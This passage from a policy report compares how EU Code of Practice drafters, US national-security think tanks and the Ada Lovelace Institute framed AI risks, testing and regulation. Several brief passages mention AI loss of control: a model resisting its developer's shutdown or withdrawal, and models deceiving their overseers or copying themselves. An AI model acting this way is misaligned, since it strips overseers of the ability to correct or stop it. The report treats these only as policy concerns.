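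People from companies, universities and campaign groups sent the AI Office 427 submissions before drafting began, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), which campaigns for human rights in AI policy, belonged to three of the working groups, including the one on risk assessment. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, had contributed since September 2024. Its *Feedback to third draft of the AI Act's Code of Practice* (2025) thanked the chairs for their openness and for a workshop with civil-society groups.

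People most concerned about discrimination and people most concerned about loss of control worked on the same document. But this was weaker cooperation than writing a draft together, because they only commented on drafts and the chairs and vice-chairs decided what to keep.

### From six risks to four

The first draft came out on 14 November 2024, according to CSIS's *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*. DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the general-purpose AI code* lists the draft's six types of risk: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, the use of models to automate AI research, manipulation, and large-scale discrimination.

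In December the chairs divided the risks in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* into "selected" systemic risks and "additional risks for consideration". Critics complained that this created a hierarchy in which considering the risk of large-scale discrimination was optional.

The third draft, published in March 2025, listed four selected risks that every provider had to assess. Risks involving discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material were on a separate list. A provider had to assess one of these only if it was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

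| Version | Main list | Discrimination and other fundamental rights |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Six types of risk | Large-scale discrimination on the main list |
| Second draft, December 2024 | "Selected" risks, including loss of human oversight | Fundamental rights among the "additional" risks |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks, weapons, manipulation, loss of control | On a separate list, assessed only under certain conditions |
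| Final text, July 2025 | The same four | Companies must consider them, but can conclude that they are not systemic |

The final text defines its four risks in detail. The weapons category covers help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks and accidents. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Cyber offence means large-scale, sophisticated attacks. Harmful manipulation means distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers, and it includes exploiting people because of characteristics such as race or sex. This is the only mention of anything close to discrimination in the four definitions.

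### What remains of discrimination in the final text

The chairs partly restored fundamental rights in the final version. Companies must now start from five broad types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and draw on a list of examples that covers discrimination and privacy. They then analyse each candidate risk and decide whether it is systemic.

Suppose a company is about to release a model that employers will use to screen job applications, and finds that it gives lower ratings to applicants who write in a minority dialect. The company would have to put discrimination on its initial list of risks, then ask whether the risk has three essential characteristics: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread widely through products built on the model. If older and weaker models show the same bias, the company can conclude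 that the risk lacks the first characteristic and stop assessing it. It has to assess all four specified risks, which include weapons, whatever it thinks of them.

Even if the company decides that discrimination is a systemic risk, it has more freedom in judging what is acceptable than it has for the four specified risks. For each of those four, it must define measurable tiers based mainly on what a model can do, including at least one that the model has not reached. For any other risk, it can use different criteria if tiers are unsuitable.

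Discrimination also appears among the possible sources of risk, as "discriminatory bias", a tendency companies should look for in a model. The chairs added an entry to the final version for capabilities that could cause persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights.

The rules on incidents treat the two sets of harms more equally. A company must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days and a death within ten. It has 15 days to report that its model was involved in breaking EU laws that protect fundamental rights. A company could therefore decide before release that discrimination was not a systemic risk, and still have to report a serious case of it afterwards.

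### The drafters' reasons

In notes to the third draft, the chairs gave two main reasons for shortening the list. First, the Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and the chairs had narrowed the list to risks that fit this condition. Second, they said other rules dealt better with the risks they had removed, which they emphasised were serious. They pointed to the Act's rules on AI systems, data protection law, and two EU laws on large online platforms and dominant technology companies.

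The Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, answered both points in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). On the legal point, it argued that a risk can also become systemic through scale. When thousands of products rely on one model, they can all inherit its bias, even if that bias is not new. The Act's lead negotiators took a similar view in a letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, according to Tech Policy Press's *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional*.

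The definition supports the chairs' position because it separately requires that a systemic risk be specific to high-impact capabilities, so wide use alone does not seem to be enough. But as CDT pointed out, the Act's explanatory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of systemic risk, so legislators evidently expected some discrimination to meet that condition. The final version fits both passages better than the third draft did because companies have to consider discrimination before ruling it out, though it leaves that judgement to the company that wants to sell the model.

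CDT also cited evidence that discrimination can meet the chairs' own test. In the study it cited, larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones but were more prejudiced against people who used it. If this pattern holds generally, some bias grows with capability, and a company could not dismiss it as a problem shared with older models. A single study of one dialect does not show that the pattern is general, but it is a good reason to test each new model.

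Its reply on other laws was stronger. Most of the Act's protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, such as hiring tools, rather than to the models inside them. The maker of a hiring tool has to check its own data for bias, but may know little about how the model's developer trained the model. Under the third draft, the developer had to record how it looked for bias in its data, but did not have to share those records with the toolmaker. The law on online platforms requires risk assessments only from services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the law on dominant companies requires no assessment of fundamental rights.

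Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, made the practical case for regulating the model by comparing the model to a car engine. Regulators set safety standards for the engine instead of separately certifying every car that uses it. The comparison works well for bias that a model acquires in training, but less well for bias that comes from an employer's instructions, which only a check of the finished tool would find.

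Other organisations objected to the third draft on broader grounds. CDT's *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a joint letter to Virkkunen, protested that measures against child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent had also become voluntary. Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, thought it was a mistake to keep even the four remaining risks. Its *EU AI Act* called cyber offence by far the most concrete of the four, warned that the list would exclude smaller developers and researchers, and argued that companies should work on more immediate concerns instead of predicting technology years ahead. This resembles the distraction argument from AI ethics, with an added concern for small developers.

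### The expert survey

*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer et al., 2024), published on the day the first draft appeared, surveyed experts on what companies should do about such risks. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute. Bommasani was a co-author, but the researchers say the study was unrelated to Bommasani's role in the code.

Of the 303 experts invited, 76 completed the survey. Twenty-nine specialised in AI safety, 14 in discrimination and bias, 13 in democratic processes, 12 in weapons and 8 in critical infrastructure. The experts rated how well each of 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk: disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, weapons and other threats to public health, and harmful bias and discrimination.

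| Measure | Experts who agreed it would work, lowest to highest across the four risks |
|---|---|
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Risk assessments before release | 70–86% |
| Third-party audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protection for whistleblowers | 66–75% |

Almost two-thirds of the experts also included third-party audits among the ten measures they would combine. Uuk and colleagues report particularly strong consensus across the groups of experts on the first three measures in the table. The percentages are weaker evidence of agreement between groups, because they pool all 76 people. An agreement rate of 62% is about 47 people, which would be possible even if all 14 specialists in discrimination had disagreed.

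The conditions of the survey also made agreement easier. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them, and they did not have to consider its cost. Only 8% of them worked in industry, compared with 17% of those invited. In their written comments, some doubted that audits would be good at finding bias or dangers that develop slowly. The results are good evidence that audits and incident reports appeal to people with different concerns, but they probably overstate support for any actual law.

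### Why the list is harder to agree on

Three of the survey's four risk categories roughly match risks in the final code. For example, disruption of critical sectors overlaps with cyberattacks, and damage to democracy overlaps with manipulation. The survey's fourth category is discrimination, while the code's fourth risk is loss of control. Experts could support audits under either list, but auditors would do different work depending on which list they used.

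The survey covered each risk separately, so an expert could endorse audits for both weapons and discrimination without having to choose between them. The chairs of the code, however, had to decide what companies must spend money on. Each risk that companies are required to assess means more tests, more specialists and another possible reason to delay a release. Anyone whose concern is missing from the list still has to rely on the company, even if the audit is excellent. Under the third draft, as CDT complained, outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had identified and had no duty to look for any it had missed.

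Incident reporting avoids part of this problem because a company does not have to predict which harm will occur, only to report it once it knows that its model was involved. Adding fundamental rights to a list of reportable incidents takes little work, whereas adding them to the list of required assessments would mean new tests for every model. This may be why the chairs kept fundamental rights in the incident rules throughout the last two versions while changing the assessment rules.

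### Enforcement since August 2026

The Act's duties for these models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine companies for breaking them until 2 August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The difference between the two groups of risks matters more now that companies can face penalties. If a signatory releases a model without assessing whether it could help someone build a weapon, the Commission can point to a required step the company skipped. But if the company considered discrimination and decided it was not systemic, officials would have to show that its reasoning was wrong. They would need evidence about how bias changes as models become more capable, and staff who can evaluate that evidence. The chairs of the European Commission's safety chapter recommended in July 2025 that the AI Office expand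 its safety unit to 100 people.

They also asked the Commission to announce that it would enforce the systemic-risk duties only for risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. That would give companies more certainty about what to test. It would also make the Commission less likely to penalize a company for ignoring discrimination, unless someone could show that the most advanced models had made discrimination worse.

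## CSET, RAND and the national-security approach

Researchers at several Washington think tanks start with what a hostile government or a terrorist group could do with a model, and whether the United States would be ready. The chairs of the EU's code, by contrast, had to decide which harms a company should look for in its own model. The think-tank researchers write about the same tests and thresholds as other policy researchers, but they don't obviously belong to either AI ethics or AI safety.

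### The institutions and their audience

Jason Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown's CSET, which opened in 2019. It hires people with data, foreign-language and technical skills and national-security experience, according to CSET's *Annual Report 2025* (2026). Its researchers recently analysed thousands of procurement documents from China's army and found that the army's AI suppliers included newer companies as well as traditional state-owned contractors. CSET also keeps AGORA, a public collection of AI laws and policies that editors summarise and label. Its staff brief officials, and its statement of values describes them as "trusted advisors to the national security community".

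RAND is much older, and runs four research centres on national and homeland security for the federal government (Alstott, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023). Matheny now heads it. He told a Senate subcommittee in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that he had run the intelligence agencies' research programme, worked in the White House, and served on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Jeff Alstott, a senior scientist at RAND, had also worked for the intelligence research programme and the White House. Open Philanthropy has funded both RAND and CSET.

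Two other think tanks, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) and the Special Competitive Studies Project, work in a similar way. CNAS publishes reports with recommendations for particular agencies. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, chaired the commission on which Matheny served and then founded the Special Competitive Studies Project to continue the commission's work on American competitiveness.

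### How the approach reasons

Researchers in this field ask who might use a technology against the country, whether the government could notice and respond in time, and who is ahead. Matheny (2023) was pessimistic about the government's ability to respond. In *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*, he told the Senate that companies outside the usual security rules drive AI development, that AI advances faster than agencies can reorganise, and that most of the people able to assess it work in industry.

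In the CNAS report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, Egan, Michaels and Withers (2025) add that companies own almost 94% of the computing power in the United States. They want the government to spot dangerous abilities early, change its rules quickly and practise responding to accidents. They also warn against waiting for complete evidence, because a disaster could turn the public against AI as Three Mile Island and Chernobyl turned it against nuclear power. This argument should appeal to officials who want America to lead in AI, since it presents safety as a way to stay ahead. It would be less persuasive to a safety researcher who would accept slower American progress in AI in return for greater safety.

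Who is ahead matters most if a small lead could be decisive. RAND's Jim Mitre told senators that AI able to outperform people might suddenly produce a "decisive wonder weapon", according to The Washington Times (2025). His example was a system so good at finding holes in an enemy's cyberdefences that the first country to have it would gain a large advantage.

Suppose a new model can find unknown flaws in the software that runs power stations. An ethics researcher might ask who would compensate people for a blackout. A safety researcher might ask whether the developer can stop the model from exploiting a flaw that nobody told it to exploit. A national-security researcher would want to know how soon a rival state will have a similar model, and whether American power companies can repair their software first.

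The usual tools of this approach follow from those concerns. Export controls delay a rival by limiting its supply of chips. They achieve much less if the rival can steal a finished model's weights, because it then gets the results of training without the chips needed for training. This is why researchers who take this approach are interested in making developers protect their weights. Classified testing lets officials learn what a model can do without telling attackers which attacks work, but it also prevents outside researchers from checking the tests.

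### The chip export controls

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later, after Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just within the limits.

CSET's connection with this policy is fairly well documented. It published a paper on the importance of AI chips about a year before shortages made the chip supply chain front-page news. Matheny joined the White House in March 2021 and brought in Ben Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reports that Georgetown kept paying Buchanan and that the government reimbursed it. Congress had created this arrangement so that agencies could borrow experts. The news site Semafor called Buchanan "one of the key architects"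 of the chip restrictions. Buchanan told the Examiner he had followed all the ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

The claim that CSET's research caused the controls is an inference. Matheny had left the White House by the end of June 2022, before the rule came out, although he could have helped prepare it. The idea was also not new. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker note in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that the United States restricted exports of high-performance computers to the Soviet Union in the 1970s. Officials could have reached the same policy without CSET, though perhaps later or with less technical detail.

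In May 2025, the Trump administration rescinded a chip export rule that covered most of the world, which President Biden had issued in his last days in office. That rule was much wider than the one the Examiner says the administration rescinded.

Both AI safety and AI ethics researchers can find reasons to support export controls. For safety researchers, the controls mean fewer frontier developers to watch. Khlaaf and her co-authors, who approach the subject from AI ethics, think existing controls may be enough for chips and software. They suggest extending controls to data that could support military surveillance and targeting, which includes a great deal of ordinary people's personal information. This would restrict data brokers and AI companies as well as chip makers.

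### RAND and the 2023 executive order

On 19 September 2023, Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on advanced AI and biosecurity. Biden signed his executive order on AI on 30 October. The table compares the recommendations with the order, combining the two on gene synthesis.

| Alstott's testimony | The executive order |
|---|---|
| Owners report clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips, protect them, and identify customers who run very large computations | Owners report clusters capable of 10^20 operations a second; planned rules would make cloud companies report foreign customers who train large models |
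| Developers protect models from theft, perhaps above 10^26 operations | Developers report how they protect models, above 10^26 operations |
| Independent assessors examine frontier models, and unsafe ones may have to wait | Developers report the results of their own tests |
| Companies and agencies share safety problems under legal protection | No direct equivalent in the sections on frontier models |
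| Gene synthesis companies identify customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences | Conditions on federal research funding encourage screening |

The order most resembles Alstott's proposals in its compute threshold, which is the same number, and resembles them less elsewhere. An H100 chip can do about 10^15 operations a second in the number format then usual for training, so the order's threshold for clusters was roughly 100,000 chips, ten times Alstott's. Alstott had also proposed independent assessments, which he compared to the government's reviews of rocket launches. But the order only required developers to send the government information, including the results of their own tests (Federal Register, 2023).

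Senator Ted Cruz, who opposed the order, wrote in a letter to Matheny that it captured all six recommendations and that RAND had an "outsized role" in drafting it (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The comparison above does not support the first claim, because the order omits independent assessment. The second claim has better support, since Cruz cites a Politico report that Alstott and other RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, particularly for the section on safety and security.

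RAND has described a smaller role for itself. Its spokesperson, as quoted by Cruz, said it had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. A spokesperson later told Fox News that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order. By Cruz's account, however, Matheny had said before the signing that RAND had helped with the drafting. Both statements could be true if Matheny's staff did the work.

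RAND's contribution is therefore well documented, but it is unclear whether the ideas originated there. Alstott had worked on technology and security in the White House before joining RAND, so he may have brought some of the six proposals with him. Others were also discussing reporting, testing and security for frontier models by the summer of 2023, when *Frontier AI Regulation* came out.

The order's legal basis helps explain why officials wanted advice from a security think tank. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a law on supplies for national defence, to make companies report on their models. He relied on an existing national emergency over cyberattacks for the rules on foreign customers. A president who describes AI as a security matter can impose some duties without waiting for Congress, but another president can remove them just as quickly. Donald Trump revoked the order on his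 first day back in office.

### Where the work overlaps with safety and ethics

These think tanks come closest to AI safety in their work on biological and cyber attacks. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) reports that Matheny warned at a hearing in April 2023 of grave risks from large models that could help develop cyber weapons, biological weapons and disinformation campaigns. That September, Alstott went further and told senators that existing models could help people carry out biological attacks that would cause pandemics. His written testimony gave no test results to support this. It also listed "progressively more general intelligence" as a danger alongside biological, cyber and nuclear weapons, which suggests that he was worried about more than misuse.

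In summer 2025 CSET also held a private workshop on the automation of AI research, a central concern of the safety camp. Some safety researchers fear that such automation could speed up AI development beyond anyone's control. The participants disagreed strongly, but CSET identified where they unexpectedly agreed and what data might settle their remaining disagreements.

There is also a smaller overlap with ethics. One CSET researcher, quoted in the annual report, argued that companies should use AI to support human workers, respect creative rights and be open about their systems. Another opposed a federal freeze on state AI laws in 2025, arguing that it would hurt innovation and endanger national security. Unions and consumer advocates opposed a similar freeze proposed in 2026, but for a different reason.

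People from these fields have also testified together before Congress. At a Senate hearing on AI in March 2023 (U.S. Senate, 2023), Matheny testified alongside Alexandra Reeve Givens of the Center for Democracy & Technology and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who had helped write the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

### Conflicts over military AI, surveillance and China

Ethics researchers disagree most with national-security researchers about the American government's own use of AI. One of CSET's priorities is to study how the United States can "responsibly adopt AI for national security missions". Many ethics researchers and human rights groups doubt that the government should use AI for some of those missions at all.

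*Mind the Gap* is the most detailed statement of this view. Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West work at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies AI and corporate power, and Meredith Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal. They argue that policymakers have concentrated on the possibility that AI will help someone build a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, while neglecting its present use in military intelligence, surveillance and targeting. They have four main reasons:

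- Compute thresholds exempted most military uses of AI when they wrote.
- Commercial models learn from personal data, which can also help an army or a hostile state track people and choose targets.
- An army that relies on a commercial model inherits its weaknesses, including attacks that use only the model's public interface.
- Keeping weights secret gives limited protection, since attackers can extract some training data and copy much of a model's behaviour by asking it questions.

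Khlaaf and colleagues propose keeping military systems and personal data separate from commercial models. Their argument about weights is the least convincing, because someone who copies a model through its public interface gets an imitation, whereas someone who steals the weights gets the model itself and can remove its safeguards. Their main examples, Israel's Lavender and Gospel, also come from older technology. Khlaaf and colleagues link both systems to a high civilian death toll in Gaza but acknowledge that neither is a general-purpose model.

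Events have strengthened their point about present use. By March 2026 the American military was using AI to help plan air attacks on Iran. Khlaaf told NBC News that speed was "really a cover for indiscriminate targeting" when the models were so inaccurate. The AI Now Institute has since worked with the monitoring group Airwars on *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, a visual guide to AI in warfare. A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

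Defenders of these systems reply that people still decide when to shoot. Democracy Now! quoted one who promised that people always would, and who said AI tools could reduce hours or days of work to seconds. These two claims are in tension. Suppose a system proposes 300 targets a day and 5% are wrong. An officer who spent a minute on each would finish in five hours, but could do little more than check that the software had filled in the form. To find the 15 mistakes, the officer would have to repeat some of the slow work that the software replaced.

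In June 2026, organisations and individuals signed Amnesty International's *Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Warfare*, which called on companies and governments to stop supplying AI for military kill chains. A researcher who studies how to adopt military AI responsibly could help make that AI more accurate, but could not meet the statement's demand.

The dispute over surveillance is about whose rights count. Anthropic resisted the use of its models for mass surveillance, but only inside the United States. Tech Policy Press' *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans* criticises this limit because it leaves everyone else unprotected. National-security law commonly distinguishes between citizens and foreigners. Human rights campaigners reject that distinction, and the data used to train commercial models comes from people in many countries.

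Rivalry with China causes more disagreement with the safety camp. A country that thinks second place is dangerous has a reason to skip tests that would delay its models, although a lead can also give it time for tests. Security researchers also support some contact with rivals. Alstott told the Senate that the United States must communicate responsibly with its competitors, and Egan and colleagues recommend discussing how to respond to AI accidents even with adversaries. Security researchers can therefore support both chip controls and talks with China, much as governments negotiated over nuclear weapons while spying on each other.

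### From the Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US AI Safety Institute grew out of the 2023 executive order and was part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. In June 2025 the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a few months after Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

The choice between "safety" and "security" can affect what officials test. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) explains that "security" usually implies an attacker, while "safety" also covers a system that fails on its own. It compares worrying only about misuse to worrying about who is flying an aircraft while ignoring the aircraft's condition. The article, published before the US institute changed its name, urged the institute to keep working on both, whatever it was called.

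By November 2026 the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government had adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI, although some experts considered it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The name change is therefore not evidence of new interest in the risks of superintelligent systems.

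Trump's June 2026 executive order on AI changed the centre's position more than either change of name did. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. The order rules out reading this as a compulsory licence.

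This test is narrower than California's definition of catastrophic risk. It would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen, or one that resisted its developer's control, unless the model was also good at cyberattacks. Ropes & Gray's *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls it a significant choice to have an intelligence agency lead the evaluation of commercial AI.

In May, CAISI signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI* (2026). Miller's *Federal AI Testing Body Limits Public Findings Amid National Security Concerns* (2026) reports that the National Cyber Director told CAISI in June to stop publishing its evaluations of advanced models. By November, officials had also asked its staff to report informally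 to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). People outside government now have less evidence to judge CAISI's work and more reason to question its independence.

Alignment remains part of federal policy, however. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a shift from AI safety towards protecting systems against attack. It also summarises a presidential memorandum of 5 June that requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", which is much what safety researchers have wanted for all advanced AI.

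### Positions in the disputes of 2026

Technology executives fought the June order before Trump signed it. He withdrew a draft on 21 May, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) names Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks as key lobbyists against it. The draft would reportedly have let the government examine models for up to 90 days, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The administration settled the details of the voluntary scheme in August but had still not published them as of 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

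CNAS takes no institutional positions, so its researchers' proposals are the best guide to their views. Seven months before the order, Egan and colleagues had recommended making CAISI the government's lead agency on AI risk and funding it adequately. They also wanted regular reports to Congress, protection for whistleblowers, and a plan to make testing compulsory if voluntary cooperation failed. Trump gave the lead to the NSA and kept the scheme voluntary. On these points, the researchers' proposals were closer to what the safety camp wanted than to what the administration did.

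Such a plan would address a weakness that the Congressional Research Service identified: a voluntary scheme misses any developer that declines to take part, and 30 days may be too short to find every danger. Besides seeking cooperation, the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber abilities.

Buchanan publicly signed the letter on embedded evaluators in September, which called for far more openness than classified testing offers. People with a background in national security therefore do not necessarily favor secrecy.

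### A third camp or a shared vocabulary

CSET and RAND have a good claim to belong to a third camp, judging by their venues, funders and priorities. Their researchers move between intelligence agencies, the White House and think tanks, and often speak to the same committees. The three witnesses at Alstott's hearing came from RAND, CSET and the Center for Strategic and International Studies, all institutions with a strong interest in security (U.S. Senate, 2023). CSET and RAND's priorities also lead to work that the other two camps probably wouldn't do, such as tracking the Chinese army's purchases. Funding is the weakest part of the claim, because Open Philanthropy also paid for much of AI safety.

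The opposing case is that "national security" is vocabulary people use to persuade officials. Alstott used it to argue for reports, tests and secure model weights, which safety researchers already wanted. Khlaaf and colleagues write about proliferation, adversaries and attack vectors, but want less AI in the military. The CSET researcher who defended state AI laws made a security argument for a policy that many ethics groups supported. People have a practical reason to use this vocabulary even if their main concern is something else, because a president can also gain legal powers through a security argument.

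If China gave up advanced AI, CSET's study of Chinese procurement would lose much of its purpose, and so would export controls designed to keep China behind. Most of Alstott's six proposals would still be useful, because terrorists could still misuse a model and developers could still lose control of one. This suggests that the work on strategic competition belongs to a third camp, while much of RAND's advice on frontier models could have come from AI safety researchers.

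## The Ada Lovelace Institute and Britain's turn to frontier safety

The Ada Lovelace Institute in London came to frontier AI through subjects more familiar in AI ethics, while the Washington think tanks came to it through national security. The Nuffield Foundation, a charitable trust, set up Ada in 2018 and funds it. In its early years, Ada's researchers worked mostly on how companies and governments use people's data, on biometric technologies such as face recognition, and on AI in public services. In 2023 the British government put extreme risks from frontier AI at the centre of its AI policy, and Ada had to decide whether to oppose the new subject, ignore it or take it up.

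### The argument before Bletchley

The government's white paper on AI regulation had left most AI to existing regulators. In April 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, a government team with an initial £100 million to study the most advanced models. He then called an international summit on AI safety for 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The agenda focused on technical ways to prevent extreme harm from misuse or loss of control. The minister Viscount Camrose later acknowledged, in a transcript published by UK Parliament, that the government's emphasis had shifted towards safety after the white paper.

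Ada's staff thought the government was using the word "safety" too narrowly. In *Seizing the ‘AI moment’*, Davies and Birtwistle (2023) divided the harms from AI into four kinds and argued that "AI safety" could reasonably cover them all. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Mission critical* (2023) followed in October and compared each kind with a harm that British regulators already deal with in another industry.

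| Kind of harm | Example from AI | Example from another industry | What regulators do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | Poor working conditions for people who help build AI | Radiation exposure at nuclear sites | Limit workers' exposure |
| Accident | Discrimination in sifting job applications | Medicines that do not work or harm patients | Demand evidence before sale |
| Misuse | Misinformation written with a chatbot | Money laundering through banks | Require identity checks and fine banks that skip them |
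| Structural | Economic power in the hands of a few companies | Greenhouse gases from gas and electricity | Run renewable energy and efficiency schemes |

The table is a good answer to the claim that AI is too new to regulate. Loss of control is the hardest risk to fit into the table. It would presumably count as an accident, but an AI system, unlike a faulty medicine, might try to stop its maker from withdrawing it.

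Davies and Birtwistle favoured a broad definition mainly because they thought the danger of a system depends on where people use it as well as on what it can do. They overstated the problem when they warned that a definition based mainly on extreme risks would leave out every existing system. According to Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*, the institute that grew out of the Taskforce evaluated 16 models in its first year, and some of its tests were on models already available to the public. But the warning was fair for simpler software, since the institute was testing frontier models.

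Davies and Birtwistle also denied that the two sets of concerns had to compete. They argued that testing before release, clarifying developers' responsibilities and giving the public a say would help with many kinds of harm. They made this argument almost a year before it appeared in Arnold and Toner's agenda.

*Mission critical* also draws practical lessons from other industries. In every industry Ada's researchers looked at, regulators had statutory powers, and none relied on companies' promises alone. Those regulators also had large budgets and staffs. In 2022 the Office for Nuclear Regulation had a budget of about £90 million and 671 employees, and the Civil Aviation Authority had £140 million and 1,270. The Taskforce's £100 million was meant to last 18 months, or about £67 million a year. That is more than the rail and road regulator's £36 million, but the Taskforce was a research team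 and could not order a company to do anything.

A government also needs its own sources of information, or it will depend on the companies it regulates. Ada's researchers suggested copying the Climate Change Committee, which advises ministers but answers to Parliament. They acknowledged that the comparison is imperfect because AI researchers, unlike climate scientists, do not agree about the danger.

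Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger of the University of Edinburgh objected to the government's choice of experts. The Taskforce's first progress report had announced an advisory board drawn from AI research and national security, and plans to hire more technical specialists. In the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, Vallor and Luger gave examples of engineers who had missed dangers because they knew too little about the people using their products. Car designers used crash-test dummies shaped like the average man, and crashes killed women at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen through the skin, worked less well on darker skin, and during the Covid pandemic they failed to detect dangerously low levels in some patients.

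These examples support involving more kinds of experts in testing a product. They are less relevant to testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, though even that requires knowing what mistakes beginners make in a laboratory. Vallor and Luger also asked who gets to decide which risks are high enough to prioritize. Engineers can measure how often a model deceives its overseers, but they can't settle by measurement whether that matters more than people being wrongly refused benefits.

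### What the new institute took on

At the summit the government turned the Taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute (AISI). On paper, it met its critics some of the way. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), officials defined AI safety to include psychological, social and economic harm, to individuals as well as to nations. They expected early tests to cover:

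- abilities that could help someone commit cybercrime, spread disinformation or acquire weapons;
- effects on society, including privacy harms, manipulation, biased answers and systemic discrimination;
- how well a model's safeguards stand up to attack;
- loss of control, including whether models can deceive their overseers or copy themselves.

For the tests of social effects, officials planned to build on the work of the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI), Ada, and Bridging Responsible AI Divides (BRAID), the research programme that Vallor and Luger direct. They also thanked civil-society organisations that had shown interest in lending staff.

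However, the institute was not a regulator. It would not certify models as safe or decide whether companies could release them, and it needed companies' permission to test models before release, which some refused. Rowe, in *MPs on AI*, reports that a House of Commons committee found in 2024 that the institute had been unable to get early access to some developers' models, despite what companies had agreed at the summit.

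### Ada's study of model evaluations

Researchers at the Ada Lovelace Institute had meanwhile begun to study such tests themselves. *Under the radar?* (2024) reviews research on evaluating foundation models, the general-purpose models on which companies build other products, and draws on interviews with 16 experts: six academics, four people from AI developers, four from independent evaluators, a consultant and someone from a government body. BRAID funded the study.

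They concluded that evaluations are useful but cannot by themselves show that a model is safe. A result may not hold for a different version of the model or in a different setting. For example, a company that trains a model further for its own product may accidentally remove some of the safeguards.

Suppose a model correctly answers 95% of exam questions about welfare rules, and a local council puts the model on its website. People who use it describe their circumstances in their own words and leave out details that an exam question would include, so the score is a poor guide to how many of them will get the right answer. The score also doesn't measure what happens to those who get a wrong answer.

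Developers can also game the tests by training a model on the questions that evaluators will ask, or by choosing the evaluations on which it does well. Even results that have not been gamed may make little difference, since interviewees reported that evaluations did not always affect what companies did or whether they released a model.

Ada's researchers ranked three uses for evaluations by how practical each was at the time: helping governments explore which risks deserve attention, helping regulators investigate a particular model or company, and, last, deciding whether a model may go on sale. They also wanted regulators to be able to block models that appear unsafe, but a regulator without reliable tests may block a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. It could still act on other evidence, such as a series of serious incidents or a developer's refusal to give evaluators access.

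The study also made Ada's earlier comparison with other industries harder to defend. Its researchers observed that aerospace and medicine have strong theories behind their safety tests, while nobody has a comparable theory of foundation models. A statutory regulator might still be a good idea, but one with the Civil Aviation Authority's budget would know much less about AI models than aviation inspectors know about aircraft.

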